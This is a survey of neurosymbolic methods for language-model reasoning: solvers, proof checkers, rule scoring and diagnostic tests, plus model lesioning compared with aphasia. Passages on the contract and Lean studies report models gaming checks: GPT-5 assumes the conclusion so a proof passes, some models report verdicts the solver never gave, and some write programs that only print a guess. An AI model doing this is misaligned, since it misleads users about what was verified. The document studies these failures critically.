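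| Assumption | With "badge → entry" | With "entry → badge" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana entered | No contradiction | No contradiction |
| Ana didn't enter | Contradiction | No contradiction |
| Solver's conclusion | Ana entered | The question is open |

The solver makes no mistake in either case, and it produces no error message because both translations are well-formed logic. The reversed rule would also lose a correct conclusion. If Ben has no badge, the correct translation implies that he didn't enter, but the reversed one doesn't determine whether he did.

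### Using symbols to choose the rule

In *Symbolic Working Memory Enhances Language Models for Complex Rule Application*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 was good at applying one rule but did worse when a problem needed several, especially if the prompt listed them out of order. They gave the model an external memory that held every fact and rule in both English and symbols.

At each step, a program searched the memory for a rule whose conditions matched known facts, and GPT-4 applied the rule to infer a new fact. For example, if Thomas is James's grandson and Dolores is Thomas's sister, the program could find the rule about a grandson's sister, and GPT-4 could conclude that Dolores is James's granddaughter. The new fact then went into the memory for the next step.

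| Task | GPT-4 reasoning step by step | GPT-4 with symbolic memory |
|---|---|---|
| Family relationships | 84% | 92% |
| Deductions from stated rules (ProofWriter) | 61% | 77% |
| Law school admission puzzles (AR-LSAT) | 41% | 70% |
| Tracking the contents of boxes | 92% | 100% |

Selecting the relevant rule is part of executive control, so in this system the symbolic memory took over some of the control and GPT-4 applied the rules. When GPT-4 had to choose the rules itself, its accuracy on family relationships fell from 92% to 83%. When a fixed program applied the rules instead of GPT-4, accuracy on the hardest ProofWriter problems fell from 75% to 52%, probably because the program couldn't handle small differences in wording. Matching rules to facts is a narrow kind of control, though, and the memory would not help a model reject a plausible but wrong answer.

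The overall scores also mix two methods. On the admission puzzles, the symbolic system completed only 45 of 80 and got 42 right. For the other 35 it fell back on GPT-4's ordinary reasoning, which got 14 right. The completed puzzles may have been easier, so 42 out of 45 probably overstates how reliable the symbolic method is. One of the main causes of error was that the model turned some sentences into facts incompletely or inaccurately, for example because they contained several facts.

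### Programs that run but say the wrong thing

A formalisation can fail because the program does not run, or because it runs but misstates the problem. The accuracy of the whole system is the share of programs that run multiplied by the share of those that give the right answer.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured both shares for GPT-4o on 230 of the admission puzzles. The model wrote one program per puzzle and could repair it after receiving the solver's error message.

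| Repairs allowed | Programs that ran | Running programs that were right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% |

With two repairs, nearly every program ran, but more than half of those gave a wrong answer. With a third, slightly more programs ran but accuracy fell. Some of that drop may be chance, but a model can also remove an error message by changing what the program means.

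Ni and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write 20 programs for each puzzle and discard those that fail a check. For each program, the model drafts a plan in English, writes the code from it and repairs the code up to twice. Each puzzle has exactly one correct option, so the system discards any program that allows none of the options or more than one. It then chooses an answer by a vote among the remaining programs. For GPT-4, voting alone gave 45% accuracy, and discarding the failed programs first raised this to 78%.

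This works because an exam guarantees something about the answer in advance, which other problems may not. If Ana's employer demanded a definite yes or no, the same filter would discard the correct badge rule, which gives no definite answer, and keep the reversed rule because it gives one. Even on the admission puzzles, about one in eight of the answers GPT-4o reached this way was wrong. In 13 of its 50 failures, a correct program passed the filter but lost the vote. In the other 37, no correct program passed the filter.

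### Does the formal language matter?

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared five formats in which a model could write its rules. One was DIMACS, a compact code that solvers read directly. If 1 stands for "has a badge", 2 stands for "entered" and 0 ends the rule, the correct badge rule is "-2 1 0", meaning "didn't enter, or has a badge". The reversed rule is "-1 2 0". Three other formats used Python libraries (PySAT, CPMpy and SymPy), and in the fifth the model wrote its formulas in words.

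They scored each formula by comparing the situations it allows with those the correct formula allows. For Ana, there are four possible situations:

| Situation | Correct rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Badge, entered | Allowed | Allowed |
| Badge, didn't enter | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No badge, entered | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No badge, didn't enter | Allowed | Allowed |

Precision is the share of situations allowed by the model's rule that are really allowed, which here is two out of three. Recall is the share of really allowed situations that the model's rule allows, also two out of three. The F1 score combines them:

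F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reversed badge rule therefore scores 0.67, which sounds respectable for a rule that lets in people without badges.

The table gives averages across open-weight models on two of the benchmarks, a new one with 18 varied tasks and an existing set of logic puzzles called SATBench.

| Format | F1, new benchmark | Syntax errors | F1, SATBench | Syntax errors |
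|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIMACS | 0.36 | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.4% |
| Formulas in words | 0.33 | 31.8% | 0.92 | 1.0% |
| PySAT | 0.45 | 31.1% | 0.87 | 7.0% |
| CPMpy | 0.58 | 30.3% | 0.88 | 9.4% |
| SymPy | 0.55 | 30.8% | 0.88 | 4.9% |

DIMACS had the fewest syntax errors on both benchmarks, but on SATBench it was the least accurate format by a wide margin. It has almost no grammar, which makes syntax errors unlikely but doesn't help a model translate the meaning correctly. No single format was best in every case.

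The choice of model mattered more. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.79 on the new benchmark, while Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters averaged 0.04. With the best format and prompt, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of them were exactly equivalent to the expert's. Two smaller models produced no usable formula for six and seven of the tasks, respectively.

These results overstate how well the models can formalise rules unaided, because whoever wrote the descriptions had already done part of the work. Bortolotti and colleagues gave the models a list of variables and explained what each one meant, so the models didn't have to decide to represent badges and entry. More detailed descriptions of the rules also raised the average F1 from 0.33 to 0.46.

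### When the model does better alone

Hybrids helped older models a great deal. Whether they help current ones depends on the task and on how much effort goes into the translation. Ni and colleagues compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with ten attempts at writing and filtering programs:

| Model | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 72.2% |
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 93.8% |
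| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7% | 95.4% |

Kimi-K2.5 had almost no room to improve. Ni and colleagues found that eight of the 230 puzzles had the wrong answer marked as correct and that the question in another didn't match its text, so a perfect reasoner would score only about 96%.

The hybrid also uses far more tokens. With 20 attempts, GPT-4o used about 125,000 per puzzle, compared with 2,000 for one ordinary answer. But a vote among 20 ordinary answers didn't match the hybrid's results, and was right only 38% of the time.

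A simpler hybrid did worse. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 100 problems each in scheduling meetings, planning trips, arranging to meet friends around a city, and solving logic grid puzzles. The models either answered directly or wrote a program to find the answer, and they could revise the program up to five times if it crashed or found no solution.

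The models did better alone in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and task, according to the paper's breakdown, although its abstract says 15. The four models trained to think, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, did better alone in 12 of their 16 combinations, and the other two did so in four of their eight. On trip planning, the hardest task, the models consistently did better alone.

The hybrids also got much worse as problems grew. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half that on the fifth with the fewest. This is surprising because large problems should favour a solver. Ten meetings with five possible slots each can be arranged in 5^10 ways, or nearly ten million. A model working alone has to search through these arrangements, while a formaliser only has to describe the ten meetings and their constraints.

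The horizon formula suggests why. A model that translates each constraint correctly 95% of the time will translate five constraints without a mistake 77% of the time, but 20 constraints only 36%. The solver makes the search reliable, but translation is still a long task in which one mistake can make the result wrong.

Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 programs by hand for errors. Most of the errors in meaning (95% for Qwen3) were constraints that the model had included but defined wrongly. For example, one program treated the start of a time slot as its end. Missing constraints were much less common, although the paper's introduction names them as a main cause. Error messages helped the models fix crashes and many of the programs that found no plan, but a program that prints a wrong plan produces no error message to prompt a revision.

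Some models also did the solver's job themselves. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned a trip in its thinking and then wrote a program that only printed the answer. Such a system looks like a hybrid and its program runs, but the program checks nothing. The model evidently fell back on solving problems when it was instructed to formalise them, so the hybrid also had a failure of executive control.

Another hybrid shows that choosing the right solver is comparatively easy. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) had a model classify each problem and send it to one of four solvers. GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98% of the time, and the full system scored 92.1% on a mixture of five datasets. Without a solver, GPT-4o scored at most 75.1%, even with a hint about the type of problem.

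The exception was FOLIO, whose problems need a richer logic with statements about "all" and "some". The hybrid scored 69.1% on it, while GPT-4o with only the hint scored 76.0%. The hybrid did far worse with small models. On the mixture, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 48.7% by answering directly and 8.0% with the solvers. Training Llama on GPT-4o's translations raised the hybrid's score to 41.0%, still below the score for direct answers. The weakest models make the most execution errors, but a solver is therefore least useful to them because they also struggle to write something it can run.

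### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Unlike most logic puzzles, contracts don't usually state everything a solver needs. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 610 examples based on real non-disclosure agreements. Given a clause, a model had to decide whether a second statement followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

One clause lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. It doesn't strictly follow that the recipient can't use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, because the clause doesn't state that the agreement lists the purpose of disclosure. A lawyer might well accept the inference, but a formal proof requires adding that assumption.

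Five models each did the task in three ways. In the first, the model judged the two statements directly. In the other two, it translated them into logic, then either gave a verdict itself or left the verdict to the Z3 solver. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model still had no usable program after three rounds of repair.

| Model | Simple prompt | Logic, model's verdict | Logic, solver's verdict | No usable program |
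|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 83% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 65% | 60% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 64% | 45% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65% | 69% | 48% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 59% | 42% | 29% |

Only Claude scored higher with the solver than with the simple prompt. Answering "neither" every time would have scored 48%, more than Llama or DeepSeek scored with the solver. Unusable programs explain only part of the solver's poor results. If they count as wrong answers, as they appear to, DeepSeek's remaining programs were right about 59% of the time, still below its score with the simple prompt.

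The types of error also differed. With the simple prompt, models usually erred by saying that a statement followed when it didn't. DeepSeek with the solver mostly erred by saying that a statement didn't follow when it did, because its translations left out something the conclusion needed. Telling models to write down their assumptions didn't prevent every error. For one clause about returning materials, the translation included obligations that weren't in the contract.

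These errors arise partly from gaps in semantic knowledge, since translating a contract requires knowing what people in business take for granted. They also arise partly because the question is ambiguous. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and they mostly disagreed about whether a statement followed from the clause or was merely consistent with it. A solver can't decide which assumptions a court would accept.

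The middle column shows a fault at the reporting stage. Wang and colleagues told the models to run the solver and base their verdicts on its output, but the models often reported that a statement followed from or contradicted the clause when the program had returned "neither". The rate ranged from 15% for GPT-OSS to 53% for Qwen, though Qwen's falls to 29% when unusable programs are excluded. The researchers call this scope laundering, because it gives an informal judgement the authority of a formal one. So although Claude's 83% may be the best score in the table, a reader can't treat it as the result of a logical proof.

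### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and the stated assumptions. Unlike a solver, it doesn't need to find the proof, which the model can do by any method. Checkers are very effective against errors of execution because they show where a mistake is and let the model try again.

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026. The models contributed the ideas and strategy, which proof checkers do not provide. Checkers verified some of the proofs, so nobody had to follow every step of those. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians think it means, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and much of it can rely on definitions others have already examined.

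Everyday reasoning offers less protection against translation errors because, as Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, a model translating an ordinary argument has to invent the whole formal vocabulary itself. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and asked for proofs in Lean, a widely used proof checker. One error they looked for was a reversed rule, as in the badge example.

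When the models wrote the translation and proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic tendency to add whatever assumption would make the proof work. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs passed the checker, and when the models were free to choose their answer, their definite answers were right 94–98% of the time. When they couldn't prove something, they usually reported that, even if the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

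Splitting the task into two steps caused more trouble. The model first translated the problem, then received its own translation with instructions to prove the conclusion without changing anything. In 107 of 909 attempts, GPT-5 added an assumption anyway. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed further, it added the conclusion itself as an assumption. Lean accepts such a proof because a statement follows from itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after earlier attempts had failed, which suggests that it stopped following one instruction while trying to satisfy another.

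DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation in the second stage, but it could make errors in the first. In one problem, the premise was that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. The inference depends on the unstated fact that Tokyo hosted those games. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but couldn't complete the proof, so it added the conclusion as an assumption. It then reported its answer as "uncertain", apparently because it had detected that the proof was flawed.

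Both proofs passed. The researchers could catch GPT-5's addition by comparing the two stages, but DeepSeek-R1's version did not change between them. Another language model, which they used to look for bad translations, also missed DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation.

### Rules that score the model's answers

All these systems depend on translating each new problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes NESYS, a method that avoids this step. NESYS predicts what will happen after an agent acts, such as which page a shopping site will show after a click. A language model gives each candidate answer a probability, and a set of short Python programs, called rules, adjusts those probabilities. The method therefore doesn't depend on the language model reading or following the rules.

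Each rule gives a candidate a score, normally between −1 and 1, and stays at zero when it doesn't apply. The system multiplies each score by a weight for that rule and adds up the results to get a total, E. If the model gave the candidate probability p, its new score is

p × e^(γE), where γ = 1 + ln(highest p) − ln(lowest p)

Suppose the model gives the wrong page a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.1. Then γ is 1 + ln 6, or about 2.8. If the rules give the right page a total of 1 and the wrong page 0, the right page's new score is 0.1 × e^2.8, or about 1.6, which is higher than the wrong page's 0.6. The formula ensures that a full point from the rules can overturn the model's preference, however strong it was. With half a point, the right page would reach only 0.4 and stay below the wrong page.

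GPT-5-mini wrote the rules in advance from the smaller model's mistakes on practice questions. The researchers kept a rule only if it improved results on those questions. They then trained the smaller model, mainly on cases the rules didn't cover, and added rules for its remaining errors. The table shows accuracy on new multiple-choice questions about simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The third row shows WALL-E, a rival method that puts rules into the prompt.

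| Method | ScienceWorld, Llama 1B | ScienceWorld, Qwen 4B | WebShop, Llama 1B | WebShop, Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 61.7% | 68.5% | 45.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules alone | 54.7% | 58.4% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| Rules in the prompt | 59.5% | 68.1% | 46.1% | 46.2% |
| NESYS | 68.3% | 71.0% | 92.2% | 92.6% |

Putting rules in the prompt did not help either model on WebShop, while applying them outside the model doubled the accuracy. This is the best evidence here that a symbolic module can repair a failure to follow rules. The models may have ignored the rules or failed to understand them, and scoring the candidates outside the model avoids both problems.

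The results are weaker evidence for combining the language model with rules. On WebShop, the rules alone did nearly as well as the hybrid, so the language model added very little. Combining them did help on the science questions. Both language models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones might use rules in a prompt much better.

The rules also supplied knowledge of how the website works, such as what appears after a search, which GPT-5-mini inferred from examples with known answers. The improvement therefore combines better rule-following with facts the small models may have lacked. NESYS is also limited to selecting from the candidates it has.

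### Robots with rules for moving

Robot planning uses rules more strictly, by preventing the planner from considering illegal moves. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), a robot's rule for the Tower of Hanoi allows it to move a disk only if nothing is on top of the disk or its destination, the disk is in its recorded position, and the destination is larger than the disk. After each move, the rule updates the record of what each disk rests on.

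A planner with this rule can't put a large disk on a small one, and it never loses track of the position. A language model that lists the moves has to follow the rule and track the position itself. The robot's neural part handles physical movement, which the system divides into reaching for a disk, picking it up, reaching the destination and letting go.

But the rule already contains most of the puzzle's structure. Once a system describes the world in terms of "on", "clear" and "greater", it can solve the three-disk puzzle by searching for a sequence of just seven moves. A network that has to infer all this from camera images starts with much less information, so comparing the two directly would measure the value of that description as well as that of symbolic planning. The rule also can't help if the system misidentifies the top disk from the camera image.

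*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to longer household-style tasks. A model that handles images explores and describes the starting situation, and a search procedure then plans under explicit rules about which actions are possible. Open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did substantially better this way than larger models that chose actions directly from images, and they generated fewer tokens. However, the plan still depends on an accurate description. If the model records a closed cupboard as open, the planner will produce a plan that fits the description but not the actual room.

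### Is Claude Code a hybrid?

Gary Marcus, who has argued for decades that neural networks need symbolic machinery, calls Claude Code neurosymbolic. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs it. Critics reply that this reduces his thesis to tool use. If running a program is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then so is using a calculator, and almost nobody has objected to giving language models calculators.

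On a broad definition of a neurosymbolic hybrid, Marcus is right about Claude Code, which would be much less useful without the programs it runs. His critics are also right that this is little evidence of what the network itself can do, since it may or may not be able to do the same tasks without those programs.

It is more useful to distinguish hybrids by what controls when the symbolic module is used. In Draft-and-Prune, an ordinary program sends every puzzle to the solver and discards the bad translations. In NESYS, the rules score every candidate. A programming agent usually decides whether to run a test and what to do if it fails. That leaves much of the executive control with the language model, which may skip the tool, as when models ran code for only some of the Stroop lists. It may also write a program that just prints its own guess, or report a result that the solver did not return.

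Success with Claude Code is good evidence that language models benefit from tools, but it only weakly supports the claim that they need a symbolic component to make them follow a rule. A fairer test of that claim would give the same model the same tools under two conditions. In one, the model could ignore the tools. In the other, a fixed program would make the model use them and check the result.

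## Which tests would tell a control failure from a knowledge failure?

Making a model use its tools would show whether the tools help, but not why it failed without them. A program that looks up a fact, one that does a calculation and one that blocks a forbidden answer can all correct the same wrong answer. To find the cause, researchers can change one thing about a task at a time and see which errors disappear.

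### Seven tests

The table shows what each explanation predicts for seven such changes. The predictions in the third column are for a fact that is missing from the model's parameters altogether.

| Test | If control failed | If the fact is missing | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the facts in the prompt | The habitual answer often still wins | Most errors disappear | A supplied fact is also a reminder, which can help weak recall or weaken the habit |
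| Supply the executor, such as a solver | Little change, unless the program also enforces the neglected rule | Little change, because the solver has no facts of its own | The model may mistranslate the problem |
| Replace familiar words with invented ones, with the facts in the prompt both times | Errors fall, because invented words trigger no habit | No difference, because the prompt supplies the facts either way | Invented words can be harder to keep track of |
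| Add conflict with a habit | Errors rise, and most are the habitual answer | Errors are about as common without the conflict | Facts that conflict with a habit may also be rarer |
| Lengthen the task | Habitual answers become more common later on | The same items fail wherever they appear | Execution errors also build up |
| Rephrase the question | Some wordings weaken the habit and bring out the right answer | Every wording fails, apart from lucky guesses | Rewording can also help weak recall |
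| Cue the answer, for example with its first letters | The right cue helps, and a misleading one brings out a competitor | A cue helps no more than guessing would | The cue rules out many wrong guesses |

Supplying the facts in the prompt is a good first test, but the result is more informative when the model still gets the answer wrong. If the prompt says that Canberra is Australia's capital and the model still answers "Sydney", a missing fact can't be the reason. If the model now answers "Canberra", it may have lacked the fact or failed to recall it. In the questions about pairs of scientists, for example, errors almost disappeared when the prompt included both profiles, even though the models had often known the decisive facts.

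Adding a conflict can help with those cases, but the comparison also needs neutral questions, which have no especially tempting wrong answer. Asking for the capital of France is not a suitable neutral question, because a model that always names the largest city will answer "Paris" without knowing anything about capitals. The neutral facts should also be about as common in ordinary text as the conflicting ones. If the model recalls the neutral facts well and fails mainly where a familiar wrong answer competes, a control failure is the more likely explanation.

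Rephrasing and cueing are better at showing that a model knows a fact than at showing why the model failed to produce it. If rewording a question about Australia's capital reliably gets the answer "Canberra", the model knew the fact, but either poor recall or poor control could explain the earlier failure.

Lengthening the task can't separate control failures from execution failures unless researchers also examine the types of error. If a model is listing many capitals, increasingly naming largest cities instead would suggest a loss of control, while giving the correct capitals in the wrong order would suggest a failure of execution.

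### Supplying facts and a solver together

Testing one aid at a time can mislead, because some problems need both. In a two-by-two design, the model is tested on the same problems with no aid, with each aid alone, and with both. In this invented example, a model attempts 100 problems under each condition.

| Problems solved (invented numbers) | No solver | Solver run on the model's own formalisation |
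|---|---|---|
| Facts not supplied | 40 | 70 |
| Facts supplied | 50 | 95 |

Facts alone add 10 problems to the 40 that the model solves unaided, and the solver alone adds 30. Suppose that an aid never makes the model fail a problem it would otherwise have solved, and that no problem can be fixed by either aid on its own. The 100 problems then divide like this:

- 40 needed no help.
- 10 lacked only facts.
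- 30 lacked only reliable execution.
- 15 lacked both, because 95 − 40 − 10 − 30 = 15.
- 5 remain unsolved.

Of the 60 failures, 25 involved a fact that the model lacked or couldn't recall. Supplying facts alone repaired 10 of these, and the other 15 could be detected only once a solver took over the steps. Someone who tested only the effect of supplying facts would therefore wrongly conclude that knowledge hardly mattered.

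The assumption that no problem can be fixed by each aid on its own could easily be wrong. A model might forget a fact in the middle of a long calculation, and then either a reminder of the fact or a solver that took over the calculation would fix the problem. If five problems could be fixed either way, the same four totals would mean that the model lacked only facts on 5 other problems, only execution on 25 and both on 20. The totals fit both divisions, so researchers need the results for each problem to tell which is right.

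Those results would also show when an aid does harm. A net gain of 30 might consist of 35 repairs and five new errors, and new errors are likely because solvers often lowered the scores of weaker models. Some repairs will also be due to chance. If the model has a 10% chance of solving each failed problem on a second try, it will solve about six of the 60 without any aid. Repeating the unaided condition would show how many repairs to expect by chance.

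The design doesn't test control directly. A solver carries out steps reliably, but it also never departs from the rules in its program, so some of the 30 problems it repaired could have been control failures. Researchers could check by comparing how much the solver helps on neutral problems and on problems that conflict with a habit. If it helps about equally on both, it is probably repairing execution, but if it helps mainly on the conflicting problems, it is probably making up for weak control.

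### Who translates the problem, and who solves it?

In the example, the solver worked on the model's own formalisation. If that model had been bad at translating problems, its execution errors might not have shown up. A second invented model illustrates why. It receives the facts in every condition, but either the model or a human expert writes the formalisation, and either the model or a solver works out the answer from it.

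| Problems solved out of 100 (invented numbers) | Model works out the answer | Solver works out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's formalisation | 50 | 55 |
| Expert's formalisation | 60 | 98 |

The model makes many execution errors, but the solver can't repair them when the problem has been mistranslated. The solver therefore adds only five correct answers with the model's formalisation, which makes the model's execution look better than it is. With the expert's formalisation, it adds 38. The solver's own score rises from 55 to 98 when the expert translates, so mistranslation also caused many failures.

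The expert's version must not add facts that are missing from the model's prompt. If it states that Canberra is Australia's capital and the prompt doesn't, the comparison measures knowledge as well as translation. Unstated assumptions cause a similar problem. Trained annotators often disagreed about what followed from a clause in a contract, so an expert who formalised such a clause would partly be deciding the answer. The method works better for puzzles and calculations, where people agree on what the problem says.

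### Why thinking doesn't separate the explanations

The simpler experiment of turning on a model's thinking and seeing what improves would not show which kind of failure caused an error. Thinking helped models recall stored facts, keep a running total for longer and ignore the distracting letters in the flanker task, so an error it fixes could have come from poor recall, poor execution or poor control.

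*IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tests whether thinking mainly improves knowledge or reasoning, using 144 pairs of science problems that require the same steps but different facts. In one pair, the first problem is to find the pressure of a gas and the second is to find the pH of an acid. For both, the model has to recall a formula, put in the numbers and calculate.

If thinking improved the steps themselves, it should help with both problems in a pair. Abdaljalil and colleagues made five comparisons, some between a reasoning model and an ordinary one and others between the same model with thinking on and off. Across the five, they found 69 cases in which the thinking version gained on a pair by solving a problem that the ordinary version had failed. In 63 of them (91%), it gained on only one of the two problems. They conclude that on short science problems, thinking works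 mainly as extended knowledge retrieval.

The 91% is much weaker evidence than it looks because it includes pairs in which the ordinary version had already solved the other problem, leaving no room for improvement on it. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems without thinking, and thinking fixes a random half of the remaining errors. The model will then improve on exactly one problem in 9.5% of pairs and on both in 0.25%. About 97% of the pairs with any gain will therefore suggest that the gain depended on knowledge, whatever caused the errors.

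The measure would also count random arithmetic slips as knowledge-dependent, which Abdaljalil and colleagues partly acknowledge by describing it as an upper bound. The steps aren't always equally hard. The gas problem takes only multiplication and division, while the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm. Every model also received a prompt to reason step by step, so even the ordinary versions produced some intermediate text.

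A more informative measure would include only pairs in which the model failed both problems without thinking. If thinking then fixed both, better execution would be a plausible explanation. If it usually fixed only one, better recall would be more likely, provided the calculations were equally hard.

### Benchmarks that score knowledge and reasoning separately

The simplest way to score knowledge and reasoning separately is to sort whole benchmarks into two groups. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, sorted 24 benchmarks by whether most of the questions mainly required recalling facts or working something out. They averaged the results within each group to give each of 16 models a knowledge score and a reasoning score.

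Wang and colleagues stress that most tasks require both control and knowledge, so the scores can't explain any particular wrong answer. A model might also get a lower reasoning score just because the reasoning benchmarks are harder. Wang and colleagues also measured how attention and activity changed from layer to layer in some smaller models, but they don't claim that these patterns cause the difference in performance.

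Sorting individual questions is more precise. Abdaljalil and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier labelled only 32.8% of a set of biomedical questions as requiring multi-step reasoning. But *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) points out that such a label can't show what a particular model knows. Its test, KRUX, holds knowledge constant across models, so one model can't beat another just by knowing more.

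*SynthWorlds* (2025) compares models in two worlds where everything is connected in the same way, but one uses real names and the other uses invented ones. Models answer questions that require several linked facts and navigate between pages. They do better in the world with real names, where they can use what they already know. Giving them ways to look up information narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

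If missing facts were the whole explanation, good access to the documents should have closed that gap. Models may be better at finding and linking information about familiar things, or they may still be answering partly from memory. Either way, familiar names helped more than they hurt on these tasks. So a model that does worse with invented words may still have learned the rule.

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tests knowledge and reasoning on the same cases. Models judge statements about clinical trials and answer separate questions that test whether they have the knowledge and understand the principle each case requires. This method is close to the one used with the pairs of scientists, and it is the best of these designs for explaining an individual error.

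All five benchmarks contrast knowledge with "reasoning", which can include choosing the steps, keeping to the rule and carrying the steps out. A model with a high knowledge score and a low reasoning score could therefore have poor control, poor execution or both. To tell these apart, a benchmark would also need matched questions with and without a tempting wrong answer, and a condition in which a program carries out the steps.

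### Which signs carry over from patients?

Psychologists have used several signs to tell lost knowledge from poor control, and some are much more useful for models than others.

Whether a failure involves rare items is one of the least reliable tests for telling a control failure from a knowledge failure. In patients, trouble with rare items suggests damaged storage, but in frontier models it mostly reflects poor recall. The smallest models often never stored the obscure facts. Only a separate test of whether the model encoded a fact can distinguish poor recall from missing knowledge.

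Consistency of errors carries over better to language models, but only if it extends across different kinds of task, as it did in the dementia patients. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times may just have a strong tendency to produce it. In the clinical benchmark, models' errors were highly consistent across attempts, which *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* interprets as systematic use of a shortcut. A missing fact should cause failures in completion, direct questions and multiple choice, apart from lucky guesses.

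Cues should also help distinguish the two failures, if researchers account for guessing. Giving a model "Can" as the start of Australia's capital may bring out a stored fact, but it also leaves few cities to guess from. Researchers could measure the guessing by giving the same kind of cue for facts that can't be in the training data, such as events after training ended. They could also try misleading cues. A model that answers correctly without the cue but gives a related wrong answer with it would resemble the stroke patients who called a tiger a lion.

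Correlations with general executive tests are much less useful, because a model's poor score on one control task is weak evidence of how it will do on another, or of why it got a capital city wrong.

Unlike doctors, researchers can create a case whose cause they already know. They could train a small network on invented countries, leaving out some capitals so that the network lacks those facts. For other countries, they could include the capital but mention the largest city 50 times as often, which would create a strong competing habit. Running the seven tests on this network would show which of them identify the right cause. A test that worked on a small network might not work on a large one, but a test that failed on the small one would be hard to trust.

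### Damaging a model to imitate aphasia

Researchers can damage a model far more precisely than a stroke damages a brain, by switching off chosen components or adding noise to their parameters. Several studies in 2026 did this and compared the results with aphasia, language problems caused by brain damage.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (January 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried to reproduce two types of aphasia in language models. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and little grammar but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Wang and colleagues trained copies of two models on transcripts of patients' speech to find the components most involved in each type, then scrambled up to 2% of the components in the original models.

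Scrambling the selected components did more harm than scrambling the same number of random ones. Asked "How are you today?", a model with Broca-type damage answered "Yes", and one with Wernicke-type damage answered "You are not an AI model." But the main measure was a single score for overall language ability, which showed that both types of damage made the models worse, but not that each type spared what the other harmed. In the more conventional of the two models, both types ended up lowering the score by about the same amount.

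*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal made a model's output resemble the speech of a person with aphasia. The models told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich, and a classifier judged whether the output resembled aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia or Wernicke's aphasia. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and aphasia type.

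The two specific types overlapped heavily, however. For a given model and task, the heads damaged to produce Broca-like speech and those damaged to produce Wernicke-like speech had a median overlap of 54% of the smaller set. On new prompts, the damaged models still had language problems, but only one of 184 scored answers showed the intended type. The search had found ways to make a model produce a certain kind of answer to one prompt, which is different from finding the part that handles grammar or meaning.

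In November, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. They added noise to LLaVA, a model that handles images as well as text, and asked it to name 175 pictures that 88 stroke patients had also named. They sorted the responses into eight categories, including correct answers, and checked whether the model and the patients gave each kind of response to the same pictures.

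Six of the eight categories matched moderately well, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The exceptions were real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat" (0.11), and made-up words unrelated to it (0.08). Yang and colleagues had predicted both exceptions because LLaVA has no stage at which it assembles speech sounds. Made-up words that do sound like the target fit this explanation less well, since they matched at about 0.35, though Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction about them.

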